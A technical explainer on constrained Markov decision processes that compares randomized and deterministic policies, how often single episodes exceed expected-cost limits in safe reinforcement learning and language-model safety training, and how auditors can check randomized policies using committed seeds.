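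Long-run averages do not depend on the order of events. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) consider the share of visits to each state on which the decision-maker has taken each action. Under some regularity conditions, the limits of these shares determine all the average costs, however many there are. A deterministic rule that takes the actions in the same proportions as a randomized one therefore has the same average costs. The proportions need to match only in the limit, so the decision-maker can learn them while the system runs.

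A controller can also alternate between several deterministic stationary policies, switching whenever the system reaches a chosen state (Altman and Shwartz, 1993, *Time-sharing policies for controlled Markov chains*). In the paper's setting, an optimal policy of this type always exists. With infinitely many states, it is sometimes easy to compute even though no optimal stationary policy is available.

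### Steering by the running average

A round-robin driver has to know the right proportions beforehand, but Ross also proposed a steering policy that reaches them without that knowledge. Before each late leg, the driver divides the fuel used so far by the number of legs driven, hurries if the result is below 0.2, and otherwise drives normally. The rule depends on the entire past, but the driver only has to remember a running average. Ross conjectured that steering is optimal but did not prove it.

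The conjecture is true if the decision-maker switches only when the system returns to a fixed state. In the van example, let the balance be the fuel used so far minus 0.2 units for every leg driven, and let each late leg start a new cycle. If the driver hurries, the cycle lasts four legs on average and uses one unit of fuel, so the balance rises by 0.2 on average. If the driver doesn't hurry, the cycle is a single leg and the balance falls by 0.2. Since the driver hurries only when the balance is negative, the balance keeps returning towards zero. The rises and falls must therefore cancel on average in the long run, as with the traveller's price of time, so the driver hurries in half of all cycles, which is the optimal proportion.

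The argument carries over to any finite unichain problem with one constraint. Some optimal policy randomizes in only one state, between two actions. Always taking one action or the other there gives two deterministic policies that differ only in that state. If the system eventually stopped visiting the state under one of them, it would also stop under the other, and their averages would be equal. Otherwise the system keeps returning to the state under both policies, and each return starts a new cycle.

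In *Steering Policies for Markov Decision Processes Under a Recurrence Condition*, Ma and Makowski (1988) had already proved that the running average converges to its target when such returns occur. The applications they list include a wide class of finite-state problems with one constraint. The journal version, *Steering policies for controlled Markov chains under a recurrence condition* (Ma and Makowski, 1999), derives the convergence by following individual runs, so the result applies to the average within a run and not just to the expectation.

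*Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (2026) applies the method to a sensor that reports the state of a random source to a distant monitor and may transmit in at most half of all time slots. The sensor starts transmitting once the monitor's estimate has been wrong for long enough, with a separate threshold for each estimate. With a penalty of 1.134 per transmission, the best thresholds are 1, 1 and 4 slots, and the sensor transmits 51.82 percent of the time. With a penalty of 1.135, the last threshold rises to 5, and the rate falls to 47.26 percent. No penalty gives a rate of exactly 50 percent, so the sensor switches between the two policies to reach that rate, using the first about 60 percent of the time. In simulation, the combined rate approached 50 percent about as fast as each policy, used alone, approached its own rate.

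### A schedule for discounted totals

Alternating between actions is no substitute for randomizing in a discounted problem, because earlier actions count for more. Suppose there is one state, in which a risky action earns 1 and costs 1 and a safe action earns and costs nothing. The discount factor is 0.9 and the total discounted cost may be at most 5. Taking the risky action with probability 1/2 at every step earns 5. Always taking it costs 10, so the only deterministic stationary policy within the limit is to always take the safe action, which earns nothing. Alternating costs 5.26 if the risky action comes first, which exceeds the limit, and earns only 4.74 if the safe action comes first.

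A greedy schedule does better. At each step t, the decision-maker takes the risky action if its discounted cost, 0.9ᵗ, is no more than the remaining allowance.

| Steps with the risky action | Total cost so far | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4.68559 | 0.31441 |
| 11 | 4.99940 | 0.00060 |
| 71 | 4.99996 | 0.00004 |

Steps 6 to 10 are each too expensive, since even the last of them would cost 0.349. The schedule continues in this way forever, and its total is exactly 5. As nothing in this problem is random, every run has the same discounted cost. (If 0.9 is instead the chance that the process continues after each step, only the average cost is 5.)

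The schedule can miss its target only if it skips so many steps that the remaining ones cannot use up the allowance. Let ρ be the allowance left before step t. All the steps from t onward together cost

γᵗ + γᵗ⁺¹ + … = γᵗ/(1−γ),

and at the start ρ is no larger than this sum. If the decision-maker takes the risky action, both ρ and the sum fall by γᵗ, so ρ is still no larger. If the decision-maker skips the step, then ρ < γᵗ, and the later steps can still use up ρ provided that

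γᵗ ≤ γᵗ⁺¹/(1−γ), which is the same as γ ≥ 1/2.

The sum shrinks to zero as t grows, so ρ does too. The schedule therefore uses up any allowance between zero and 1/(1−γ) when the discount factor is at least 1/2. When the discount factor is exactly 1/2, the schedule is the binary expansion of the allowance.

When the discount factor γ is below 1/2, there are gaps in the totals that deterministic plans can reach. With γ = 0.4, a decision-maker who takes the risky action at the first step has a total of at least 1, while one who skips it can reach at most 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. If the limit is 0.9, every deterministic plan earns at most 2/3, while a randomized one earns 0.9. The same choice at each later step creates further gaps. After n steps, the possible totals lie in 2ⁿ intervals with a combined length of (2γ)ⁿ/(1−γ), which tends to zero as n grows, so deterministic plans can meet almost no limit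 exactly.

In the original discounted van example, hurrying when late on legs 2 and 3 uses 0.375 of the 0.4 units of fuel allowed. A driver who continues greedily next hurries on leg 14, if the van is late then, which brings the expected total to 0.398. The driver can always use the rest later. Whenever the driver saves a unit of fuel by not hurrying on a late leg, the van is still late on the next leg, and hurrying on every late leg from there would use 1.2 units, discounted to the earlier leg. The schedule therefore uses exactly 0.4 units on average, all of it on late legs, and earns 2.6, the same as the randomized optimum. The 0.6 lost by requiring a deterministic policy was entirely due to also requiring the policy to be stationary.

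In practice, the driver could stop after leg 14 and lose less than 0.003 units of reward. But a long schedule is harder to carry out than a coin toss because the driver has to keep track of the leg number. The greedy rule also tracks only one allowance, so with several limits it may use up one and leave others partly unused.

### When no single state has positive probability

Randomness in the state can also replace the coin. Suppose the traveller who should take the slow route with probability 0.6 looks at a precise thermometer before leaving. The temperature has no effect on the trip and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 degrees. Taking the slow route below 0.6 degrees and the fast route otherwise is a deterministic policy with the same expected money, fuel and time as the random choice.

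Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, prove that this is always possible in atomless problems, which satisfy

μ(s) = 0 and P(s′|s,a) = 0 for all single states s and s′ and every action a.

Suppose the process has zero probability of starting in or moving to any particular state, just as a random point on a line has zero probability of landing on a point named in advance. Suppose also that the discount factor is below 1, the starting distribution is fixed, and there are finitely many rewards and costs, all bounded. Then for every policy, including those that use memory and randomize, there is a deterministic stationary policy with exactly the same expected discounted total for each reward and cost. So if such a problem has an optimal policy under its constraints, it has a deterministic one.

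The thermometer example is easy because temperature doesn't matter. Suppose instead that a risky action always earns 1 but costs 2u at temperature u. Taking it with probability 1/2 at every temperature earns 1/2 and costs 1/2 on average. Taking it only below 1/2 also earns 1/2 on average but costs 1/4. Taking it only between 1/4 and 3/4 matches both averages of the random policy. With more quantities to match, the policy may need to divide the temperatures into more ranges. Lyapunov's convexity theorem shows that a suitable division always exists for a single decision. Dvoretzky and colleagues used the theorem to remove randomization from one-step problems with finitely many actions. For the same reason, a statistician with continuous data can often reach an error rate of exactly 5 percent without the added randomization that a test based on five coin tosses needs.

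This example also shows why an optimal policy in an atomless problem often needs no splitting. If the cost limit is 1/2, the best policy takes the risky action whenever u is below 0.707, which earns 0.707. At the optimal price, the two actions tie only at u = 0.707, a temperature that has probability zero. In a finite problem, the state where the actions tie usually has positive probability, so the choice there affects the total reward and cost.

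With many steps, the division is harder to find, because an action changes which states come later, and a stationary policy has to treat a state the same way each time. Feinberg and Piunovskiy had earlier proved the result for deterministic policies that may depend on time. For stationary policies, they turn one deterministic policy into another by switching over more and more states. Since each single state has probability zero, the expected totals change without jumps. With one reward, the expected total therefore takes every value in between, which is enough to prove the theorem. For several rewards, the proof uses induction on the number of rewards.

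Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau gave two new proofs in their October 2025 paper on chattering policies. One starts from their theorem about those policies and takes an extreme point of the set of occupancy measures with the required totals. In an atomless problem, the extreme points of this set are exactly the occupancy measures with those totals that come from deterministic stationary policies.

In the finite theorem, each active constraint can account for one extra action, so a few randomized states may remain. In an atomless problem, if a policy randomizes on a set of states with positive probability, one can cut that set into any number of pieces. Roughly speaking, adjusting the action probabilities separately on each piece then gives more degrees of freedom than there are totals to preserve, so the policy lies between two others with the same totals and cannot be an extreme point.

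Neither the original theorem nor the new proofs guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) give conditions under which one does, including for the unbounded rewards that occur in models of consumption and investment. They find an optimal randomized stationary policy, then use the theorem to replace it with a deterministic one.

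### Learning a deterministic controller

Robots and industrial plants have continuous states and actions, such as positions and forces. In *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) use the theorem to justify searching only among deterministic policies in such systems. They consider the atomless assumption mild because physical systems are usually subject to random disturbances. Under this assumption, the achievable totals of deterministic policies form a convex set, so the best Lagrange multiplier on the constrained quantity gives the exact value of the constrained problem. A policy that is optimal for that multiplier may still break the limit, as it could for the traveller.

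Their algorithm therefore adds a small charge for large actions and another term that keeps the price λ stable. In each round, it replaces the action π(s) in every state by the action a that maximizes

A(s,a) − |a − π(s)|²/(2η),

where A(s,a) is the estimated advantage of taking a once instead of π(s), including the price and the charge, and η is the step size. It then adjusts the price a little. To guarantee convergence, Rozada and colleagues assume that, with enough of the charge on large actions, the penalized value is concave in the action, meaning that it curves downward. This assumption keeps them clear of the NP-hardness of the general search for deterministic policies.

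Concavity can also make randomizing unnecessary, even if the model isn't atomless. If two forces are available, so is their average, and when the system is linear and the rewards are concave, the average force does at least as well as a coin toss between the two. This applies to one of their main examples, a linear system with quadratic penalties. The traveller can't avoid randomizing this way, because the medium route costs more money than either of the others.

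Rozada and colleagues tested a version that learns from simulated runs against PGDual, an existing method that also adjusts a multiplier on the constraint. In the first task, an agent has to reach a point on a plane while keeping its speed down. Over 40,000 rounds, the new method's oscillations died away and it settled on a policy that met the limit. PGDual received a similar reward on average but kept fluctuating, and its final policy broke the limit. In the second task, the agent has to slow a simulated fluid to rest with a limit on total control effort, and the results after 10,000 rounds followed the same pattern. Because these experiments compare two ways of learning, they support the damping but give little evidence of how much reward a deterministic policy loses.

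The number of simulated runs in the method's guarantee grows like 1/ε¹⁸ for an error of ε, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 262,144. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* calls this rate unsatisfactory. It also argues that the algorithm handles only one constraint, and that a deterministic learner relies on the environment's noise to try out new actions, which may not be enough. Rozada and colleagues say their results extend to several constraints.

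The alternative it proposes is to train with noise and switch the noise off before deployment. There are two ways to add the noise. The first disturbs the action at every step, which is a form of state-wise randomization. The second disturbs the parameters of a deterministic policy before each run, which is a mixed policy. In both cases, the algorithm works with a penalty on the squared amount by which expected costs exceed their limits:

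expected loss + (1/(2ω)) Σ_k (excess over limit k)².

A smaller ω makes the penalty stricter. At the optimum, the excess over limit k equals ω times that limit's multiplier, so with ω = 0.01 and a multiplier of 0.8, the policy exceeds the limit by 0.008. The method handles several constraints, and under its assumptions the final policy converges to the best deterministic one once the noise is turned off. The paper reports that the method compares well with leading methods on constrained control tasks, particularly when the deployed policy is deterministic.

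Switching off the noise can change both reward and cost. Suppose the reward is the speed a, the cost is a², and the expected cost may be at most 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.3, the expected cost is the square of the average speed plus 0.09, so training leads to an average speed of 0.954. Without the noise, the reward stays at 0.954 and the cost falls from 1 to 0.91. The deployed policy satisfies the constraint but is slightly slower than it needs to be, since a speed of 1 would be allowed. Less noise at the end of training would shrink this gap.

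Turning off the noise can also make a policy worse. Suppose a robot drives towards a pole and hits it if its sideways offset is less than 0.1. With an average offset of 0 and noise of standard deviation 1, it hits the pole in 8 percent of runs. Without the noise, it hits the pole every time. The noise made the robot pass on the left or right at random, so the designer has to replace it with an explicit choice of side. Comparing reward and cost before and after turning off the noise reveals such cases.

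### Digital states and learned policies

Strictly speaking, no digital system is atomless, because a computer can store only finitely many different states. But when every state is rare, the loss is small. Let ε be the largest probability with which the process can start in any single state or move to it in one step. The expected discounted number of visits to any state is then at most ε/(1−γ). With one cost limit, some optimal policy randomizes between two actions in a single state, and always taking one of the two complies. If rewards at a single step differ by at most R, changing the action in one state changes the total by at most R/(1−γ) per visit. The loss from using a deterministic stationary policy is therefore at most

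εR/(1−γ)².

For a discount factor of 0.9 and ε equal to one in a million, this is 0.0001R, while total rewards can differ by up to 10R. When there are several limits, removing the random choices may also push some costs slightly above them.

The bound is useless when some states are common. A simulator that resets a robot to the same pose before every run has a start of probability 1. A physical system whose other states vary continuously can still reach some single states with positive probability, such as a robot resting against a wall, a full tank or a stopped car. Board games and most software also have many such states. In these systems, the randomized optimum may again earn more than any deterministic stationary policy, so the designer has to check which states the process visits often.

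A learned policy may also be unable to use the variety in the states. The theorem allows any deterministic function of the state, including one that treats neighbouring states very differently, but a neural network trained in the usual way tends to give similar states similar actions. The variety must also be in the state that the policy observes. The van's delay in seconds varies almost continuously, so a driver who sees it could hurry at some delays and not at others. A driver who is told only that the van is late sees the same state every time it is late, and needs to count legs or flip a coin to hurry only some of the time.

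## How often single episodes exceed the limit

The four views also differ over what happens in single episodes. Policies with equal expected totals can differ greatly in how often and by how much they exceed the limit.

### One hundred steps and a limit of 20

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, with no discounting and only one state. At each step, a risky action earns 1 and costs 1, while a safe action earns and costs nothing. The expected cost may be at most 20. The decision-maker can earn the best possible expected reward, 20, in at least three ways:

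- toss a coin at every step and take the risky action with probability 0.2
- draw one policy at the start, "always risky" with probability 0.2 and "always safe" otherwise
- follow a fixed schedule with 20 risky steps.

| Policy | Episodes above 20 | Episodes above 30 | Average excess when above 20 | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at every step | 44% | 0.6% | 3.6 | 27 |
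| One draw at the start | 20% | 20% | 80 | 100 |
| Fixed schedule | 0% | 0% | None | 20 |

The number of risky steps has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4 with the coin and 40 with the draw. With the coin, about three quarters of episodes have between 16 and 24 risky steps.

The draw causes fewer than half as many violations as the coin, but its excess averages 16 units over all episodes, compared with 1.6 for the coin. The draw is therefore preferable if only the number of violations matters, and the coin is preferable if every unit above the limit is penalized. The schedule is better than both on either measure, but it works this well only because the cost of each action is certain.

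For costs that are never negative, a limit d on the expected cost C gives one general guarantee, Markov's inequality:

Pr(C ≥ t) ≤ d/t for every t > 0.

Markov's inequality, Pr(C ≥ t) ≤ d/t, holds because episodes that cost t or more contribute at least t × Pr(C ≥ t) to the expected cost, which is at most d. When d is 20, a random draw that costs 100 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise reaches this bound at t = 100, so the expected cost alone cannot give a stronger one. At t = 20 the bound is 1, so it doesn't restrict how often episodes reach or exceed the limit. For example, a decision-maker could follow a schedule of 21 risky steps, each costing 1, with probability 20/21 and otherwise always play safe. The expected cost is exactly 20, but about 95 percent of episodes exceed the limit, each by 1. If costs can be negative, Markov's inequality can fail.

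### The price of a safety margin

One way to reduce violations is to set the expected-cost limit below the cost that single episodes should not exceed. If at most 5 percent of episodes may cost more than 20, the coin's probability must fall from 0.2 to about 0.145, which reduces the expected reward by more than a quarter, to 14.5. The draw's probability of selecting "always risky" must fall from 0.2 to 0.05, which reduces the expected reward to 5, and each remaining violation still exceeds the limit by 80 units.

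These margins depend on knowing how the cost varies between episodes. A designer who knows only that costs are not negative has to rely on Markov's inequality and lower the expected-cost limit to 1, which gives up 95 percent of the reward.

Independence allows a smaller margin. De Nijs, Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *Bounding the Probability of Resource Constraint Violations in Multi-Agent MDPs*, consider agents that share a resource but act independently, without communicating. If n agents each use between 0 and 1 units, their method plans with the reduced limit

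d − √(n ln(1/α)/2),

which keeps the probability of exceeding the true limit d at or below α. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent quantities can stray from its mean. The 100 coin tosses are independent too, so we can apply it to them. With α = 0.05, the reduced limit is 20 − 12.2 = 7.8.

At that limit, only about one episode in 40,000 would exceed 20. De Nijs and colleagues recognize that the bound is conservative and use it as a starting point. They simulate the resulting policies, estimate how often violations occur, and raise the limit step by step until the violation rate reaches α. For the coin, this procedure would raise the limit from 7.8 towards 14.5.

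The formula does not apply to the draw, because one random event decides all 100 steps. A decision-maker who draws "always risky" with probability 0.078 has an expected cost of 7.8 but exceeds 20 in 7.8 percent of episodes, more than the permitted 5 percent. If 100 vehicles each make their own draw and share one budget, the formula applies to their total cost, because that total is a sum of independent parts.

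Leaving a margin in the coin's probability also gives up a smaller share of the reward in longer episodes. With 10,000 steps and a limit of 2,000, a probability of about 0.1935 holds the violation rate to 5 percent and gives up only 3 percent of the reward. In short episodes, counting risky steps gives up less reward than leaving a margin. Someone who tosses the original coin but plays safe after the twentieth risky step never exceeds the limit of 20 and still earns 18.4 on average.

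### Endless operation

If the process never ends, the constraint may limit the long-run average cost, here to 0.2 per step. When the coin is flipped at every step, the average cost converges to 0.2 with probability one, by the law of large numbers. The standard deviation of the average after n steps is 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 after 100 steps and 0.0004 after a million. If the policy is instead drawn once at the start, one run in five has an average cost of 1, five times the limit, however long it continues.

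The same contrast appears in every unichain problem if the policies in the draw have different average costs.

As the number of steps n grows, the coin's average cost per step settles toward 0.2, but the gap between its total cost and 0.2n tends to grow. The standard deviation of that gap is 0.4√n, or 400 units after a million steps. Tossing a coin at each step therefore suits a limit on a rate, such as average power, better than a limit on a fixed stock, such as the fuel in a tank.

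In problems that are not unichain, randomizing state by state can have the same effect as drawing one policy at the start. Suppose the process starts at a fork and never returns to it. One branch has a cost of 1 per step forever, and the other has no cost. A decision-maker who takes the costly branch with probability 0.2 randomizes only once, so a fifth of runs stay above the limit forever. If the process could return to the fork from each branch, the decision-maker could switch between branches and bring the average cost of every run to 0.2.

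### Violations that come from the environment

Removing the coin prevents only the violations that the coin causes. Suppose each risky action in the 100-step example has cost 2 with probability 1/2 and cost 0 otherwise. All expected costs stay the same.

| Policy | Episodes above 20 | Episodes above 30 | Variance of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at every step | 42% | 4.0% | 36 |
| Fixed schedule | 41% | 0.6% | 20 |

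The schedule never exceeded the limit before, but now exceeds it in 41 percent of episodes, almost as often as the coin does. Its remaining advantage is that large overshoots are rarer than with the coin.

The variance splits into one part for each source of randomness. Let U stand for all the random numbers that the policy uses. Then

Var(C) = Var(E[C | U]) + E[Var(C | U)].

The first term comes from the policy's draws. It is 16 for the coin, 1,600 for the draw at the start and zero for any deterministic policy. The second term measures how much the cost varies once these draws are fixed, and here it is 20 for all three policies. In a simulator, a designer can estimate both terms by fixing the policy's random numbers and repeating the episode with different random events in the environment.

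If the second term is large, banning random choices will prevent few violations. The designer then needs either a safety margin or a policy that responds to the cost accumulated so far, as policies for almost-sure limits do.

### Violations by trained agents

Research on safe reinforcement learning mostly limits expected cost, and its guarantees can easily be misread. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, guarantees safety during learning with high probability. The paper explains that this means every policy the method selects is likely to meet the expected-cost limit, but individual runs may still exceed it.

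Even the average can exceed the limit while an agent is still learning. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, records the violations that build up during training. P3O learned faster than two Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it had the most violations on all but one. On a humanoid robot task, its average overshoot was larger than the cost budget itself.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the costs of single episodes after training. They used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 on the expected cost of an episode of up to 1,000 steps. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest costs. The first three tasks in the table involve navigation, and in the last, a four-legged robot has to walk without going too fast. Rewards are not comparable across tasks.

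| Method | Task | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal1 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| CPO | PointGoal1 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | PointGoal2 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | PointPush1 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Ant | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

In the main comparison of five standard methods on three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so their bad episodes partly reflect unsuccessful training. The policies that met the limit on average are better evidence about expected-cost limits. CPO on PointGoal1 had an average cost of 19, but nearly three quarters of its total cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. On PointPush1, SAC-Lagrangian's average cost was only a third of the limit, but nearly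 all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes, and its worst episodes still exceeded the limit. Both policies also earned little reward, so neither solved its task well.

None of this variation came from random choices by the policy, because Tetteh and Fleming switched off the action noise for these tests. Each navigation episode had a new layout. They also used their own method to train one policy on PointGoal1 for each number of hazards they tested. With one, four and eight hazards, the reward stayed near 27, while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 to 177. The result for two hazards did not fit this pattern, and one training run per setting is too few to establish a general effect.

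Stricter limits did not solve the problem on the navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods on PointGoal1, including one that shows the agent its remaining budget and others that penalize the highest-cost episodes. As they tightened the constraints, the reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two of the walking and running tasks, however, training with a lower limit on expected cost was enough to keep the worst tenth within 25 without a severe loss of reward. They suggest that the worst episodes can be controlled only if safe, high-reward episodes are common, as they were in the walking and running tasks but not in navigation.

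A limit on each episode made more difference in a game with discrete choices. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which agents can gain points by killing harmless animals. One method limited the average number of kills to 0.5. Another subtracted a fixed penalty for each kill. A third judged every episode separately and removed almost all credit for reward if the agent killed more than one animal. The table compares agents with similar rewards, each over about 2,400 episodes.

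| Training method | Reward | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Limit within each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Limiting the average worked nearly as well as limiting each episode, probably in part because the average limit of 0.5 kills was half the number allowed per episode, which left a margin. The difference was larger in a second task, which counted every unit of wood beyond eight as a violation. At similar rewards, 55 percent of episodes had more than one violation when the average was limited, compared with 10 percent when each episode was limited. One training run on this task collapsed, so the second comparison is less reliable.

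The agents trained on single episodes could see their running totals, which might have explained their advantage. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the same information to agents trained with a fixed penalty. These agents' worst episodes did not improve, which suggests that the advantage came from the training objective.

### Language models and averages over prompts

When developers train a language model under a safety constraint, an episode usually consists of one prompt and one response, and the limit applies to the average over many prompts. Responses can vary between episodes because the model samples its words at random and because the prompts differ. So even a model that always gives the same response to the same prompt can meet the average limit while responding harmfully to some prompts.

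This approach is still in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) generates several responses to each prompt and picks the one that maximizes helpfulness minus a weighted harmfulness score. It sets the weight so that expected harmfulness over the test prompts equals the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that an earlier method, Safe RLHF, is not formally guaranteed to meet even its average limit, and proposes a method with a probabilistic guarantee.

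*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the weakness of these averages "safety compensation". There, a separate model scores each response, and a score above zero means the response is unsafe. If two responses score −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. Because scores can be negative, Markov's inequality gives no bound on the share of unsafe responses.

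RePO penalizes only the positive part of each response's score, so very safe responses cannot offset unsafe ones. Its developers compared it with Safe RLHF on two small language models.

| Model | Method | Average score | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% |

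All four averages are far below the limit of zero, but between 4 and 23 percent of responses are unsafe. The true rates may be higher, because Peng and colleagues used the same type of scoring model for training and for this test. For Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 rated only 51 percent of Safe RLHF's responses and 72 percent of RePO's as safe on a different selection of prompts.

A stricter limit on the average may not help much with the worst cases. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) compared limits on the average with limits on each training example in three tasks for small language models. It measured the average constraint value among the worst 5 percent of test examples, with lower values being better.

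| Task | Limit on the average | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 120 | 2.4 |
| Deciding when to use a tool | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, Hounie and colleagues also tightened the limit on the average, but the large violations remained. A limit on the average has a single multiplier, so it gives every example the same weight. Training can then satisfy the limit by improving easy examples far beyond what they need, while hard ones stay in violation. When each example has its own limit, it also has its own multiplier, which can rise if the example is hard. The coin's margin worked because each episode's total was the sum of many small independent amounts. A margin offers less protection when a few difficult prompts cause most of the violations.

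In the safety task, the stricter limits did not reduce helpfulness more than a limit on the average did. With a limit on each example, the model refused all the harmful test requests, and its score on a benchmark for following ordinary instructions fell by 5 percent. Reaching the same refusal rate with a limit on the average lowered that score by 9 percent.

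## Whether a randomized policy can be predicted and audited

The remaining disagreement between the four views is about oversight. McMahan lists "predictable" and "trust-worthy" among the reasons for using deterministic policies. But an auditor may want to foresee an action, reproduce it afterwards, check that the operator is using the declared policy, or justify the treatment of one person, and random choices don't affect all four equally.

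| What the auditor wants | New draw at each visit | One draw at the start | Deterministic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresee an action | Only its probability | Yes, once the result of the draw is known | Yes |
| Reproduce an action | Needs a record of every draw | Needs a record of one draw | Needs only the policy and the state |
| Check the declared policy | Hundreds of visits to each randomized state | Hundreds of episodes | One wrong action refutes it |
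| Justify one person's treatment | By defending the use of chance | By defending the use of chance | By defending the rule |

The last column assumes that the auditor sees everything the policy uses. The van driver who hurries when late on legs 2, 3 and 14 follows a deterministic rule, but someone who doesn't know the leg number can't predict what the driver will do. To check a steering policy, the auditor needs the complete fuel record.

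### How many observations a check takes

If an operator declares that the policy always takes the same action in a certain state, a single visit with a different action refutes the claim. If the real policy deviates on 5 percent of visits, observing 32 visits gives an 80 percent chance of catching a deviation, and an honest operator never fails the check.

If the operator instead declares a probability of 0.20 for some action, no single visit can contradict the declaration, so the auditor has to compare frequencies. Let p be the declared probability and q the real one. A two-sided test that wrongly accuses an honest operator 5 percent of the time, and catches the difference 80 percent of the time, needs about

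n = [1.96 √(p(1−p)) + 0.84 √(q(1−q))]² / (q−p)²

visits. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent and the 0.84 from the 80 percent.

| Declared probability | Real probability | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 32 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 161 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 36 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | 530 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | 12,700 |

If a policy is drawn only at the start of each episode, an auditor can observe at most one draw per episode. For example, the van's operator might declare an average fuel use of 0.4 but use 0.44. If drivers randomize on every late leg, they hurry with probability 0.328 instead of 0.286, and by the formula an auditor needs about 900 late legs, or 670 rounds, to detect the difference. If they draw a policy before each round, they pick "hurry whenever late" with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, which takes about 780 draws to detect. The van is never late in half of all rounds, and those rounds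 don't reveal which policy was drawn, so an auditor who sees only the driving needs about 1,570 rounds. If a system draws once and never restarts, nobody can check the declared weights by watching it.

The theorem on randomized states limits how much of this testing is necessary. With K active constraints, the operator can choose an optimal policy that randomizes in at most K states, then publish the action probabilities for those states and a single action for every other state. In the clinical trial of Baas and colleagues, without the 95 percent cap, at most two of about 1.4 million states would need published probabilities.

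Even a short list can take many trials to test. If only one trial in a thousand reaches a listed state, 530 visits require about 530,000 trials. An auditor who tests ten probabilities also needs a stricter standard for each, because every test adds a chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5 percent false-alarm rate equally among the ten tests raises the number of visits needed in each state from 530 to about 885.

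Frequencies also reveal nothing about who benefits. An operator who accepts exactly 20 percent of applicants, but secretly picks which ones, passes the test.

### Seeds that anyone can check afterwards

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) illustrates this problem with a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that the result is improper, because tails sometimes comes up. The official could also rerun the program until it gives the desired result. A result with a 1 percent chance takes 100 runs on average, and a computer can do millions in minutes.

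Their remedy is to compute all the random numbers from one short recorded number, the seed. The van's operator could use a fixed formula to turn the seed, the round number and the leg number into a number u between 0 and 1, and have the van hurry on a late leg if u is below 2/7. Anyone who later learns the seed can recompute every decision. As with a deterministic policy, one wrong action is then enough to show that the declared policy wasn't followed, so the auditor doesn't need hundreds of visits.

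This moves the problem to the choice of seed. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms*, considers an airport that searches 5 percent of travellers at random. A traveller should not know beforehand who will be searched but should be able to check afterwards that the selection was honest. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) quotes a procedure for this by the computer scientist Ed Felten:

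1. Before the checkpoint opens, the agency picks a secret number R and commits to it.
2. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, S.
3. The day's key is R + S. A fixed function of the key and a traveller's name decides whether to search that traveller.
4. At the end of the day the agency reveals R, and travellers can recompute their own results.

A commitment is like a digital sealed envelope: it hides the number, but the agency can't change it later without detection. Travellers can't predict the searches because R is secret, and the dice keep the agency from choosing whom to search.

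The agency must also finalize everything else before the random draw. If it could still change the function, it could write one that always selects certain names. Educated Guesswork, a blog, likewise says that in random tax audits the list of taxpayers and the random number generator must be final before anyone knows the seed. Even correcting a mistake afterwards is unsafe, because someone who had noticed it earlier could wait for the result before deciding whether to report it. Kroll and colleagues add that an official who knows the coming random numbers can pick favourable ones by reordering the cases.

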